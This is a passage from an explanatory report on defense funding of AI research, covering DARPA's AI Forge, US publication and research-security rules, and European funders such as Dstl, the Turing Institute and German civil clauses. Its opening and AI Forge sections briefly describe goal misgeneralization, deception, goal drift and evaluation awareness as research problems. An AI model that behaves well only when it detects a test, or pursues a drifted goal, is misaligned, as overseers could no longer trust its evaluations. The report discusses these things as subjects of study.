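Several of the challenges resemble problems that alignment researchers study. One is goal misgeneralization, in which a system learns a goal that works in training but is wrong elsewhere. Suppose engineers train a drone to return to base, and every base in the training data has a white roof. The drone may learn to fly to white roofs instead. It would then pass every test at those bases, but on its first mission abroad it could navigate competently to a hospital with a white roof.

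DARPA also asks for tests to detect deception by a system and drift in its goals. It warns that a capable agent may recognize that it is being tested and behave accordingly, a problem known as evaluation awareness. This matters to both commanders and safety researchers because good behavior in the test would then be weak evidence of good behavior afterward.

AI Forge's interpretability challenges go further than DARPA's earlier program on explainable AI, which focused mostly on explanations that users could act on. The new challenges focus on which internal mechanisms cause a decision, and whether an automated explanation is "fluent but unfaithful". This is much closer to the work David Bau and others were already doing with language models.

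Other parts of the agenda, most clearly continual learning, assume answers to questions that researchers might have wanted to ask. A system that keeps learning while in use, as in DARPA's Lifelong Learning Machines program, changes after engineers have tested it, and an enemy can feed it misleading data. DARPA holds that the operational benefits, such as adapting quickly to new conditions, outweigh these risks. A researcher can propose ways to make such learning more secure, but would have a harder time getting funding to study whether a military system should learn in the field at all, or whether retraining it once a month would be good enough.

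Under the agenda, limits on agents should also not reduce their effectiveness. One challenge is to guarantee containment "without degrading mission effectiveness", although its detailed description allows for trade-offs. Sometimes the safest design is slower because a person has to approve each important action. DARPA does provide for approval of high-stakes actions, but a proposal to slow everything down would fit poorly with a program meant to speed up AI adoption.

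### How AI Forge selects projects

Riverside Research, a nonprofit, runs the competition. It sends universities' abstracts to a Governing Council, which picks teams to present their ideas at a Pitch Day and then chooses the winners. Riverside negotiates a subcontract with each winning university. Each winning team has 12 months to do the work and then demonstrates its results to the council. The program's website, AI Forge, lists 13 government sponsors, including the Army, the Navy and US Cyber Command, but does not name the council's members.

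Each university can submit one abstract per cycle, on one challenge, with a new cycle expected about every six months. If a university submits two, reviewers read only the first that meets the rules. Carnegie Mellon therefore gets as many submissions as Central Connecticut State University, and Carnegie Mellon's administrators may have to choose among dozens of professors before any outside expert sees their ideas. Professors can partly avoid this limit by joining another university's team.

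DARPA originally expected projects to cost $750,000 to $3 million or more, with several awards a year. The first cycle had a cap of $1.5 million, excluding cloud computing, which the program supports separately. The cap is about what an average MURI team gets in a year, but MURI awards last five times as long. Professors with only a year to produce results might prefer to hire people who already know the subject, which would favor laboratories already working on these problems.

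AI Forge excludes military laboratories on campus, so its money, unlike that of DARPA's SABER program, should go to ordinary departments. Applicants must also accept conditions on licensing, nationality and information security.

In late August 2026, the AI Forge website listed 129 participating institutions and no active projects. DARPA's page about the program still mentioned no awards in late October. AI Forge shows which problems the government wants universities to work on, but it is too early to say what the universities will do with the money.

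### Does alignment displace safety engineering?

Engineers were making dangerous machines safer long before anyone worried about aligning AI, and some of them think the language of alignment is weakening safety engineering. The most detailed version of this argument is in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* by Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), who work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry.

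In traditional engineering, a system is safe if it does not harm people, the environment or important assets beyond an acceptable level, including when it works as designed. Khlaaf and Myers West describe alignment as a question of whether a system has the right intent. They argue that AI companies and safety organizations have confused the two, and that officials could approve a military system because it meets a standard that only sounds like a safety standard.

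A safety engineer would start with a threshold for acceptable risk. Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis, suggested that nuclear power should cause no more than about 100 deaths a year per million people. He thought experts should estimate risks and society should decide which to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that society has not made that decision for AI, so the companies that sell it are in effect choosing the limits.

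Thresholds like these can be very demanding. Engineers often use four safety integrity levels, which limit how often a protective function may fail when needed. At level 1 it may fail up to 10% of the time, and at level 4 no more than 0.01%. To be 95% confident of meeting the level 1 limit, engineers would need about 30 tests in a row without a failure. For level 4 they would need about 30,000, or other strong evidence such as a mathematical proof. A red team that spends a week failing to break a language model provides far weaker evidence than that.

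The engineers would then write a safety case, an argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular place. Khlaaf and Myers West complain that AI companies have borrowed the term for much vaguer claims, such as that a model will not cause a large-scale catastrophe. They also think general benchmarks are a poor basis for military decisions. Aviation regulators approve a specific aircraft design against specific requirements, and would learn little from testing a "generic" vehicle on puzzles.

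Their criticism of vague claims is persuasive, but their evidence that alignment has displaced safety engineering in the military is weaker. Their main American example is Task Force Lima, which the DoD set up to work out how to evaluate generative AI. They say it tested general capabilities instead of following established safety practice, but they do not show that the department dropped its usual safety analysis for a particular weapon because a model had done well on alignment tests. They mostly criticize companies, and some university research doesn't fit the pattern. For example, DARPA's Assured Autonomy program paid professors to prove limits on what learned systems would do, which almost anyone would call safety engineering.

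AI Forge falls in between. It calls for evidence that certification officials could use, estimates of rare but catastrophic failures, and tests that predict performance in real conditions. Khlaaf and Myers West would presumably welcome all of that. But the agenda does not set an acceptable failure rate or explain who would set one.

Supporters of military funding reasonably reply that a commander needs a drone that stops when told to, signals when it is uncertain, and behaves the same in combat as in testing. Alignment researchers want the same qualities in any powerful AI system. A method for identifying when a model behaves well only because it detects a test would be as useful to a hospital as to an army. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers discuss their work, welcomed the program as a crucial step toward getting alignment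 research into military use.

This reply is a good answer to the claim that military reliability research is useless for safety. It is a weaker answer to the case of the thief who bled to death, because the algorithm there was perfectly reliable. A safety engineer would have listed "treats the less urgent patient first" as a hazard, even if the medic wanted it, and limited how often it could happen. Within that limit, the medic's preferences could decide close cases.

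## Can researchers publish what defense agencies pay for?

Researchers can usually publish defense-funded work. Ordinary university departments mostly do fundamental research for the DoD, and they can publish the results without asking permission. Some contracts require an official's approval first, and classified work stays secret. In recent years the government has paid more attention to who does the research and which foreign institutions they have worked with, and for many AI researchers this scrutiny now matters more than any publication rule.

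### The 1985 directive

In the early 1980s, American officials feared that the Soviet bloc was improving its weapons with technology from US laboratories. In 1982 the DoD and the NSF sponsored a National Academy of Sciences study of the problem. The Academy concluded that a significant amount of technology had leaked, but that open university research had contributed little.

The Reagan administration then set its policy in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985). The directive defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely, which excludes proprietary research and product development. Agencies should leave the results of fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible, and they must classify any results that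 national security requires them to control. They should decide whether to classify the research before making an award, but they must also review awards periodically, so a professor has no absolute guarantee of being free to publish.

The directive makes an exception for restrictions that come from US statutes, which in practice mainly means export control.

NSDD-189 is a policy, not a law, so a president could withdraw it, but none has. Condoleezza Rice, then national security adviser, confirmed it within weeks of the September 11 attacks (*Condoleezza Rice Letter on NSDD-189*, 2001). The DoD later repeated the policy in a memo to the armed services, which appears in the Association of American Universities' *DOD Reaffirms that Fundamental Research Results Should be Unrestricted*. The Department of War (2026) still uses the 1985 definition of fundamental research in its guide to reviewing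 proposals.

### How a project gets the label

In the solicitation for its GARD program, DARPA asked applicants to say whether they thought their research was fundamental. It expected that teams could meet the program's goals with fundamental research, and it did not plan to restrict what those teams published.

If a team proposed something else, DARPA could help rewrite the plan so that it qualified, or the team could accept restrictions. The team would need DARPA's permission to publish if the research was very likely to reveal how well a military system performs, or a manufacturing technology that is unique and critical to defense. GARD excluded military systems and military data, so few of its teams could have faced this requirement.

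The "fundamental research" label applies to a particular piece of work, not to a whole program or institution. Under GARD's terms, a company could do restricted research while a university it hired did fundamental research on the same project, if the company explained why in its proposal. If the work stops being fundamental partway through, the stricter rules start to apply.

### The clause that requires approval

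A DoD contract for a professor's research will probably include clause 252.204-7000 of the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS). DFARS sets the department's rules for contracts, so a professor with an ordinary grant may never see the clause.

The clause, set out in DFARS's *Disclosure of Information* (2016), bars the university from releasing any unclassified information about the contract to outsiders, with three exceptions:

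- The contracting officer, the official who manages the contract, has approved the release in writing.
- The information is already public.
- The contracting officer has determined in writing that the project is fundamental research, and it involves no protected defense information.

The third exception, the one a professor needs, applies only if the officer states in writing that the project is fundamental research. Without that statement, the professor still has to ask before she publishes, even if everyone agrees that the project is fundamental research. The same requirement applies to subcontractors, who must send their requests through the company that hired them.

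The Department of Defense (2013) revised the clause to deal with fundamental research projects, after years of complaints from universities. An older report from COGR, an association of research universities, analyzed 138 cases of restrictive language in awards. Of these, 105 involved proposed limits on publication, and 47 of the 105 involved this clause. The report covered only problem cases that universities had reported, so it can't show how common such terms were among all awards. In February 2026, the department reissued the part of DFARS that governs the clause (Department of Defense, *DFARS Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Class Deviations*), so newer contracts may differ.

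### Controlled information and export rules

Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is information, such as technical data about a drone's camera, that a law or policy requires the government to protect even though it isn't classified. A university that holds CUI for the DoD has to follow a federal security standard with more than a hundred requirements, including rules on passwords and who can enter the room. GARD's contracts cited this standard but exempted fundamental research from it.

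The DoD also marks technical documents with lettered distribution statements. Statement A means anyone can read the document. Statement C limits it to US government agencies and their contractors, and Statement E limits it to the DoD. An unclassified report can therefore still be unavailable to other academics.

Under US export control law, explaining controlled technology to a foreign student in a US laboratory can count as exporting it to her home country and may require a license. The results of fundamental research are exempt, but Louisiana Tech University's *University Research* warns that a university loses this exemption if it or the professor accepts restrictions on publication or on the participation of non-US citizens. A professor who agrees to let a sponsor approve her papers may therefore need a license to share the work with a foreign student.

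### One paper under two sets of rules

Suppose a professor and her doctoral student from India invent a way to stop painted patterns from fooling an object detector. They work under a DARPA contract and use only public photographs. The contracting officer has determined in writing that the project is fundamental research. They submit their paper to a conference and post it online with the code the same day. DARPA gets a copy, but nobody there has to approve it.

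Suppose a defense company hires the professor to test the same method on footage from an Army drone. The paper would report the distance at which the drone's camera stops recognizing a vehicle, which could help an enemy. The officer therefore does not designate the project as fundamental research, and the student can't see the footage unless the university gets an export license for her. The professor keeps the footage on a secured computer.

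When the paper is ready, the professor asks the company to request approval from the contracting officer. The request has to identify the information, where it will appear and why she wants to release it, and it must arrive at least 10 business days before the planned release. The clause sets no deadline for the officer's answer, so she could easily miss the conference. The officer might approve the paper, ask her to remove the distances, or refuse. If he refuses, she may still be able to circulate a report among government contractors, but that won't help her student finish a thesis.

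As a compromise, the professor can develop the method on public photographs as fundamental research and publish it, while the company tests it on the drone and keeps the test results private. This protects her student's thesis, but other researchers never learn whether the method works on a real drone. Rules like these may be one reason published research on adversarial robustness still contains little about attacks on fielded systems.

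### Carnegie Mellon's rule on restricted research

Universities have their own policies, and some are stricter than the government's. Carnegie Mellon University defines restricted research as classified research and any other research that requires delaying publication by more than six months. It doesn't allow such research in its ordinary departments, and it keeps students out of projects whose restrictions could hinder their progress.

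Carnegie Mellon allows restricted research in two "semi-autonomous" units, one of which is the Software Engineering Institute, a DoD-funded research center. A computer scientist at the university can't study the weaknesses of a classified system in her own department, but her colleagues can do that work at the institute.

A two-month wait for a sponsor's approval to publish would not make research "restricted" under Carnegie Mellon University's definition. The approval requirement could still cause problems under export law, where the sponsor's power to refuse may matter more than the length of the wait. The university's *Export Control* page therefore urges researchers to keep their work within the fundamental research exemption, and the university's export compliance staff want to know about any award that lets a sponsor approve publications.

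Other universities set different limits. The University of California's *Identify and Safeguard Controlled Information* bars employees from agreeing, even in a side conversation, to restrict publication or the participation of foreign nationals. The University of Louisville typically declines such agreements, but its *Classified or Sensitive Research* policy allows one if, among other conditions, the research has academic merit and the secrecy won't hurt anyone's chances of tenure.

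Researchers in ordinary university departments can mostly publish what defense agencies pay for. GARD, TrojAI and the explainable AI program all produced public papers, although critics often say that military funding closes research. But departments look open partly because universities send restricted work to their military laboratories, and DARPA's SABER program relies on such laboratories. If the DoD moved money from programs like GARD to programs like SABER, professors would have less work to publish, even though their right to publish would not change.

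### AI Forge's open code and restricted roles

AI Forge is unusually open with code. DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), the request for information sent to universities in June, told those unwilling to share intellectual property not to respond. The program's rules encourage the Apache 2.0 license, which lets anyone use, change and sell the software. A team can choose a similar license if the government agrees.

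A license of this kind governs what people can do with the code once they have it, but doesn't require anyone to put it online. Still, a company or agency that receives the code can pass it on, so keeping it within a small group would be difficult.

AI Forge also treats its projects as fundamental research. Its security requirements are roughly the basic precautions any federal contractor must take with government information. Still, in the June request, DARPA asked each university whether it could handle CUI and classified research. DARPA may only have wanted to know what universities can do, or it may expect some of the work to become restricted later.

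The program is much stricter about who can take part. Only US citizens and permanent residents can be principal investigators (the professors who lead projects) or co-principal investigators. In June, DARPA expected to apply this limit to all key research staff, but the later rules on the AI Forge website are looser and allow a professor on an H-1B work visa to serve as a technical lead. She still can't be a principal investigator, the title that tenure committees look for. The principal investigator must spend at least 20% of their time on the project.

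Every foreign participant has to submit two forms, one of them justifying their involvement, and two identity documents. DARPA must approve them before they can take part in the pitch. These requirements also cover permanent residents, whom export law generally treats like citizens.

It is unclear how this fits with university policies. The website lists six University of California campuses as participants, although the university forbids restrictions on foreign nationals. It also lists Carnegie Mellon, whose export staff treat any restriction on foreign participation, or any requirement to report it, as a warning sign. A university could argue that AI Forge limits who leads a project, not who works on it. That argument would be weaker if DARPA refused to approve a particular student. The program is so new that the universities may not have had to settle the question yet.

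GARD's 2019 terms were simpler. People and organizations from outside the US could take part if they followed the applicable security and export laws, and the solicitation set no citizenship requirement for team leaders.

### Are DARPA's evaluation tools more open than companies' tools?

DARPA's defenders can point out that it pays for tools anyone can use to test AI systems. GARD's evaluation team had to deliver its testbed "in a form usable by other organizations", and every team had to hand over its source code. These terms did not require a public release, but the testbed, Armory, did become publicly available, along with data and tutorials.

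AI companies have a reason to keep some of their tests private, because competitors could learn from them and models could be trained on them. But GARD is weak evidence that DARPA has been more open than companies, because companies made much of what DARPA gave away, and IBM had released one of the main tools before the program began. A fair comparison would need to count the tools each side built and kept private, and neither publishes that number.

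DARPA was also less open with results than with tools. Its public accounts of GARD leave out the teams' final scores, while IARPA reported TrojAI's failures at length.

### Lists of foreign institutions

The DoD keeps a list of foreign institutions it considers a threat to the research it funds, called the Section 1286 list after a section of the fiscal year 2019 defense act. The list names about 130 institutes in China, Russia and Iran, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon scrutinizes US university ties to China, Russia, Iran*.

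Many of the institutions in the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2025 Lists Published in Response to Section 1286* are military academies, but others are large civilian universities with strong AI departments, such as Fudan, Shanghai Jiao Tong and the University of Science and Technology of China. Tsinghua University as a whole is not listed, but its Center for International Security and Strategy is, even though the center has held talks with American experts on the risks of military AI for years.

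From fiscal year 2026, the DoD can't pay for fundamental research that a university does in collaboration with a listed institution. A senior official can waive this rule for a particular grant. The department's 2026 guide for reviewers extends the ban to 12 other government lists, including those for sanctions and export control. Under the guide, reviewers also check each senior researcher's ties over the past five years.

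| A researcher's tie | What the 2026 guide requires |
|---|---|
| She plans to do the funded project with a colleague at Fudan | No funding, unless an official grants a waiver |
| She wrote a paper with someone at Fudan three years ago | Measures to reduce the risk, but no refusal on this ground alone |
| She had a grant from the Chinese government four years ago | Measures to reduce the risk |
| Her only tie to a listed institution ended six years ago | Nothing |

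Officials decide case by case what the measures should be. Awards with such measures also get more scrutiny. Under a January 2026 memo, the DoD has to check all of them once a year, along with at least 25% of other awards, according to the American Institute of Physics's *The Week of Jan 12*.

The guide calls international collaboration important for science, but the Section 1286 list carries a blunter warning that working with anyone at a listed institution may hurt researchers' chances of federal funding. A cautious professor who reads both may turn down a Chinese co-author whom the rules would allow.

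Some evidence suggests that universities reacted this way in 2026. In August the department ordered 30 of them, including MIT, Berkeley and Harvard, to audit their ties to listed institutions by the end of the month. *Pentagon threatens universities that have ties to 'foreign entities of concern'* (Harper, 2026) reports that the universities then took more than 80 actions to end relationships. Some of these actions were precautionary and involved institutions that were not on the list. The department praised seven universities for going "above and beyond". It didn't say how many of the relationships involved AI, or whether they were research projects or smaller ties such as student exchanges.

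Congress could impose stricter rules. University associations lobbied successfully to keep one such measure, the SAFE Research Act, out of the 2026 defense law, according to APLU's *Washington Update* (2026). A later defense bill would require universities that receive over $50 million a year in federal research money to appoint a chief research security officer, according to the AAU.

### The plan to screen professors with AI

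The DoD's inspector general, its internal watchdog, examined these checks in *Evaluation of DoD Policies and Procedures to Protect National Security Academic Research* (2025). Two people were overseeing more than 27,000 research awards, according to C4ISRNET's *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors' China ties* (2026). About 80% of the Air Force transactions that the inspector general sampled lacked documents that could reveal a conflict of interest. DARPA and the Air Force had also skipped required yearly checks on whether researchers had joined banned foreign recruitment programs.

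When C4ISRNET asked about hiring more staff, an official pointed to the January memo, which orders the department to find automated ways to vet and continuously monitor researchers. The Department of War's *The War Department Strengthens Measures to Protect DOW‑Funded Research* describes these as tools to develop "where practicable", so it isn't clear how much of the screening AI does yet.

Software is good at comparing thousands of disclosure forms with a list of names, but less reliable at working out what a connection means. A 2025 report by Republicans on a House committee, written with some help from AI tools, alleged that the Pentagon had funded 1,400 papers involving partnerships with the Chinese government. The report named a laboratory in Wuhan as the sponsor of nine papers, but the laboratory had supported only one of them, which had no American authors or federal money. The report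 also counted a Chinese paper as Pentagon-funded because it cited Pentagon-funded research.

Even a fairly accurate tool could produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 1% of the 27,000 awards have a real problem, and the tool catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It would flag 243 awards correctly and about 1,340 by mistake, so about 85% of its warnings would be wrong. The two overseers would have nearly 800 cases each. These rates are invented, but false alarms tend to outnumber real problems when problems are rare, as they probably are here.

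David Cattler, who ran the agency that vets people for security clearances, told C4ISRNET that automation is necessary at this scale but that human analysts should judge context and intent. The department won't disclose its criteria, which makes it hard for a professor to contest a mistake. Civil rights groups fear a repeat of the China Initiative, under which the Justice Department charged dozens of scientists of Chinese descent and later dropped most of the charges. *Research Security* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, recommended that funding agencies assess their safeguards against discrimination.

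### What the checks have done to research

The best causal evidence comes from medicine. Ruixue Jia and colleagues studied American life scientists after the National Institutes of Health began investigating researchers' foreign ties in 2018. Scientists who had worked with colleagues in China became less productive than similar scientists who had worked with colleagues in other countries. Relations between the United States and China were worsening in many ways at the time, so the investigations may not explain the whole difference.

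In a survey that Yu Xie and colleagues published in 2023, 45% of Chinese American researchers who had won federal grants said they would rather avoid applying for more. An advocacy group distributed the survey, and worried people may have been more likely to answer.

The available figures for AI cover where researchers work but not their collaborations. C4ISRNET cites Carnegie Endowment figures on about 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at US institutions in 2019 and had papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. In 2025, 87% of them were still in the US, so the new checks have not driven out many established researchers.

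Younger researchers may be choosing differently. Among NeurIPS authors educated in China, about 30% were still in China in 2019, 58% in 2022 and 68% in 2025, according to the Economist. Research security rules might have contributed, as might the pandemic, visa problems and the rapid growth of Chinese AI companies. Whatever the cause, American universities are losing potential doctoral students, and a laboratory that depends on defense money has less freedom to recruit them.

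In COGR's older report, limits on publication outnumbered all other restrictions by about three to one, and most of the others concerned foreign nationals. AI Forge nearly reverses that balance. An assistant professor on a work visa could help write software that anyone at Fudan University can download, but she couldn't lead the project. The main restrictions on fundamental AI research now seem to apply to people rather than papers. They affect researchers very unevenly, since a professor who is a US citizen and has never worked with anyone in China may notice little more than an extra form. Restricted research is subject to both these limits and the older ones on papers.

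## How does defense funding of AI research work in Europe?

Civilian bodies fund most university AI research in Europe, and defense ministries fund a smaller share through their own agencies. Governments have recently begun pressing civilian funders to serve military aims too, so counting only defense ministry grants would miss part of the military's influence.

Five questions help compare countries: who pays, who chooses the problems, what researchers may publish, whether universities can refuse, and what officials count as safe or trustworthy.

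### Dstl and British universities

Dstl, Britain's defense science laboratory, carries out the Ministry of Defence's main research program with companies and universities. Officials usually set the broad topics. In 2022 the ministry's chief scientific adviser funded a center for AI research at the Alan Turing Institute in London, with plans for at least five to eight new academic posts. The center's topics included the limits of AI models, learning from very little data, war gaming and ethics, according to Dstl's *Launching the AI Research Centre for Defence* (2022). A group led by the University of Exeter also won a Dstl competition for a center on data for military AI.

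Dstl shares some costs with the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a civilian funder. Dstl's *Partnering with the EPSRC funds vital defence research* lists doctoral training centers and AI hubs among their joint investments. A doctoral student at one of these centers may receive both military and civilian funding.

*Intellectual Property Rights* (2021), a standard condition in the ministry's research contracts, lets a university own what it invents and publish results from work at the lowest security level, OFFICIAL. The university must give 45 business days' notice, or about nine weeks, so that the ministry can object on grounds of national interest. If the ministry doesn't reply, the university can publish. This is less restrictive than the American clause that requires approval, under which a professor who gets no reply has to keep waiting.

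It is unclear how many academics benefit from the right to publish. In its *Defence research security* guidance, updated in February 2026, the ministry expects most academic research to be marked OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE. This marking belongs to the OFFICIAL level, but the contract condition treats it separately in its rules on patents, so the right to publish may not cover it. Researchers also need written approval before they publicize anything about a project. Those who handle the ministry's material have to pass background checks, and the ministry doesn't explain rejections.

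British universities can refuse military work, but the government wants more of them to take it on. In April 2026 the Ministry of Defence published its *Defence Universities Alliance Charter*. Members promise to expand their defense research, publicize their defense work, and let defense companies and the armed forces attend careers events. According to the charter, the ministry is also working with UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of civilian research, so that UKRI's funding gives more support to defense aims. That could affect universities outside the alliance too.

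The University of Oxford (2026) announced in July that it had joined the Defence Universities Alliance, and it promised to protect academic freedom. The University of East Anglia did not apply to be a founding member, according to its *FOI_26-186 Application to Defence Universities Alliance* (2026). Campaigners oppose the alliance. The groups named in Demilitarise Education's *Condemning the Defence Universities Alliance* (2026) include Quakers in Britain and Campaign Against Arms Trade.

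### The Alan Turing Institute dispute

The Alan Turing Institute is Britain's national institute for AI and data science. It is a charity, but it depends heavily on the government, which gave it a £100 million grant in 2024. Its main research areas were health, the environment and national security.

In July 2025 Peter Kyle, then the UK's science and technology secretary, told the chair of the Alan Turing Institute, Douglas Gurr, in a letter to put defense and national security first. Further government investment would depend on it, according to the BBC's *Minister tells Turing AI institute to focus on defence*. Kyle wrote that the institute's other work "would need to be reoriented" to support the new focus.

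In August, staff sent an anonymous complaint to the Charity Commission, warning that the institute could collapse if it lost the grant. The parts quoted in the BBC's *Staff fear UK's Turing AI Institute at risk of collapse* are mostly about management. Staff accused the leadership of misusing public funds, failing to deliver on the charity's mission and creating a "toxic internal culture". A BBC headline described the complaint as anger about the defense focus. Some staff may also have objected to military research, but the complaint is poor evidence of how many did.

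The institute gave way within weeks, agreeing on August 15 to "step up" its defense work, according to Times Higher Education's *Turing to ‘step up’ defence work after government pressure* (2025). Gurr told staff that defense would not be the "sole focus" and that some work on health and the environment would continue. The whistleblowers dismissed this as "performative", according to the BBC's *UK's Turing AI Institute responds to staff anger about defence focus*. The chief executive, Jean Innes, resigned in September.

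The number of projects that ended probably overstates the effect of Kyle's letter. Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute refocuses on security following Peter Kyle intervention* reports that the institute closed, completed or spun out 78 projects that didn't fit its new direction. In April 2025, three months before the letter, the institute's chief scientist had already said that it would keep only 22 of its 104 projects. That would have removed 82, so most of the 78 were probably already due to end before Kyle wrote.

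The letter probably had more influence on what came next. The institute began a new mission to protect energy, transport and other essential services from cyberattacks. After Innes resigned, its leaders reportedly told staff at a meeting that health and environment projects might continue with non-government money, and that ministers had no interest in research on digital society and policy. This account is secondhand, from Times Higher Education's *UK’s AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics*. The two professors who directed a successful program on AI in public services had quit in July.

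UKRI then reviewed the institute and found good science but unsatisfactory value for money. UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute* recommends a single mission with "national resilience, security and defence at its core". The new chief executive, George Williamson, used to run a government unit that builds equipment for spies. In October 2026 he said that national resilience would be the institute's main focus (Stan 2026, *UK can’t rely on AI that could be switched off*). For Williamson, this includes spotting foreign disinformation and having some AI that another country can't switch off. He also said he had seen no convincing evidence for the probabilities some people in the industry give of AI wiping out humanity.

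The Alan Turing Institute was making "positive progress" on value for money by late November, according to a midterm review described in *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (Times Higher Education, 2026).

The Turing dispute is unusually clear evidence that a government used money to turn an institution toward defense. It is weaker evidence about how funding affects individual researchers, because those whose projects left the institute could continue them at a university. The pressure came from the science ministry, not the Ministry of Defence, so statistics that sort grants by funder would still count the institute's main grant as civilian research.

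### The AI Security Institute

Britain has another national AI institute, the AI Security Institute, which pays academics to study alignment without requiring a military purpose. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, inside the science ministry that later put pressure on the Turing. Its Alignment Project funds research on keeping advanced AI systems under human control, but is much smaller than the Turing's grant. An earlier program offered £8.5 million for research on AI's effects, including risks to society as a whole.

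A professor who wants to study whether a language model hides its goals can apply to the AI Security Institute for funding without describing a military use. Fitting the same question into a project on protecting power stations would be harder but possible, since power companies may also want to know whether they can trust a model.

The AI Security Institute is civilian but has ties to the security services. When the government renamed it from the AI Safety Institute in February 2025, it said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications and work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl). In October 2026 the institute was one of the bodies behind the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), along with the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ.

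### German civil clauses

About 70 German universities now have a civil clause, a promise not to do any military research. The University of Bremen adopted the first in 1986.

The wording of these clauses affects which research they allow. Tübingen's says research should serve "peaceful purposes", and a professor could argue that helping to defend a NATO ally keeps the peace. Darmstadt's is stricter because it also requires research to be directed at civilian use. A Darmstadt professor could probably still study why image classifiers fail on altered pictures, even though an army could read her paper, but designing a defense against such pictures for a military drone would conflict with the clause.

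Universities also find the clauses hard to enforce. The German constitution protects professors' freedom of research, so a university that stopped a professor from taking a military contract might lose in court. Some clauses are closer to statements of principle than to bans. In 2013 German journalists reported that the Pentagon had paid at least 22 German universities and research institutes about $10 million since 2000.

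In Bavaria, by contrast, a state law in force since August 2024 forbids universities from limiting their research to civilian uses. It also says they should cooperate with the German armed forces, and lets the state require this when necessary for national security. Few if any Bavarian universities had a civil clause, so the ban changed little at first, but the power to require cooperation could matter more.

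In early 2025 about 200 people and organizations, supported by the education union GEW, challenged the law at Bavaria's constitutional court. Both sides appeal to academic freedom. Supporters want to protect professors who would like to work with the army from colleagues who would stop them. Opponents think that a university should be free to decide its purpose collectively, and that no ministry should be able to order scientists to cooperate. The law could be right to protect those professors and still go too far in restricting universities and compelling scientists.

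The Cyberagentur is the German agency whose work on AI security most resembles DARPA's. The federal government set it up in 2020 and owns it, and the defense and interior ministries oversee it jointly. Like DARPA, it pays outside teams. One of its projects is on robust and secure machine learning. Some of its competitions start with several teams, and the agency drops the weaker ones at each stage.

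Germany's Cyberagentur is overseen by both the defense and interior ministries, which makes it harder to apply civil clauses, the commitments some universities make to do only civilian research. The interior ministry is responsible for the police and for protecting civilian networks, so a professor could reasonably describe a method for detecting poisoned training data as civilian research. Her university's ethics committee would also have to consider that the defense ministry helped choose the problem.

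### French grants for research with two uses

France's defense innovation agency, the Agence de l'innovation de défense, gives academics more freedom to choose their problems. The armed forces ministry created it in 2018. Through ASTRID, a program older than the agency, it funds early-stage research with both civilian and military uses. The agency sets broad themes, and professors propose their own projects. France's civilian research agency, the ANR, runs the competition and organizes the scientific review.

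An ASTRID grant typically provides up to about €300,000 over at most three years. That is small compared with a DARPA award, but it could support a doctoral student and some equipment for work on problems such as classifiers that stay accurate in fog. An ordinary ASTRID grant is more like an NSF grant than a place in a DARPA program, except that a military funder has to see a use for the result.

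The agency also helps to pay for doctoral theses, but only for citizens of the European Union, Britain and Switzerland. An Indian student who could work on an ASTRID project might therefore be ineligible for a thesis grant. Researchers can publish most of the results. But some French laboratories, including civilian ones, are "restricted zones", where a newcomer needs government clearance before starting work.

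French universities can refuse defense money, but civil clauses never became common in France. The military is also part of French academic life in a way that would be unusual in Germany. The armed forces ministry oversees the École Polytechnique, one of the country's best engineering schools, and a military AI agency created in 2024 has researchers on the school's campus.

### The European Union's two funds

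Horizon Europe, the EU's main research program, has a budget of more than €90 billion for 2021 to 2027 and must focus exclusively on civilian applications. This rule restricts a project's purpose but not how others use the results. A university can't propose a missile as the application, but it can use Horizon money to make image classifiers harder to fool and publish the method, which a missile company could then adopt.

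The EU funds military projects through the European Defence Fund, which has less than a tenth of the budget of Horizon Europe, the EU's civilian research program. Roughly a third of the fund is for research, and the rest is for developing equipment. The European Commission and member states choose the topics each year. Applicants normally need partners from at least three countries, and universities often join groups led by defense companies. One project, FaRADAI, works on military AI that can learn from little data and withstand attacks. The fund can't pay for lethal autonomous weapons that don't allow meaningful human control over whom they attack, but it can pay for work on defending against them.

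The Commission wants to weaken this separation. In January 2024 it published three options: keep the rules, allow dual-use research in parts of Horizon's successor, or create a new fund for it. Many university associations preferred to keep the civilian rule. In July 2025 the Commission nevertheless proposed a €175 billion program for 2028 to 2034 that would admit dual-use projects. The European Parliament and the member states must approve it. In late 2025 they agreed to a narrower change, which lets Horizon's start-up fund invest in companies with military products.

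The change might affect AI safety research less than it seems, because work on robustness is already useful to armies. It would matter more to universities with strict civil clauses, which can currently accept any Horizon grant without asking about its military purpose but might have to check each one after 2028.

### What happened to Estonian research after 2014

Military priorities may spread through civilian research even when nobody changes the rules. Gao and Ding (2026), in *Shifting Research Funding Priorities under Geopolitical Pressure*, looked for this in Estonia, which borders Russia, after war began in Ukraine's Donbas region in 2014. They used 17,952 records of research projects from 2000 to 2019 with Estonian, European, private and other funding.

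The researchers collected 5,449 abstracts about war, crises and technologies useful in either, and paired each with an unrelated abstract from the same field and year. They then scored every Estonian project by how much more its wording resembled the first group than the second. They scored open discussion of war separately from the technical language of dual-use research, so a project on keeping sensors working despite signal jamming might score high for dual use without mentioning an army.

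Gao and Ding fitted this model to the yearly averages:

average score = α + β₁ × years since 2000 + β₂ × (1 from 2014 on, 0 before) + β₃ × years since 2014 (0 before)

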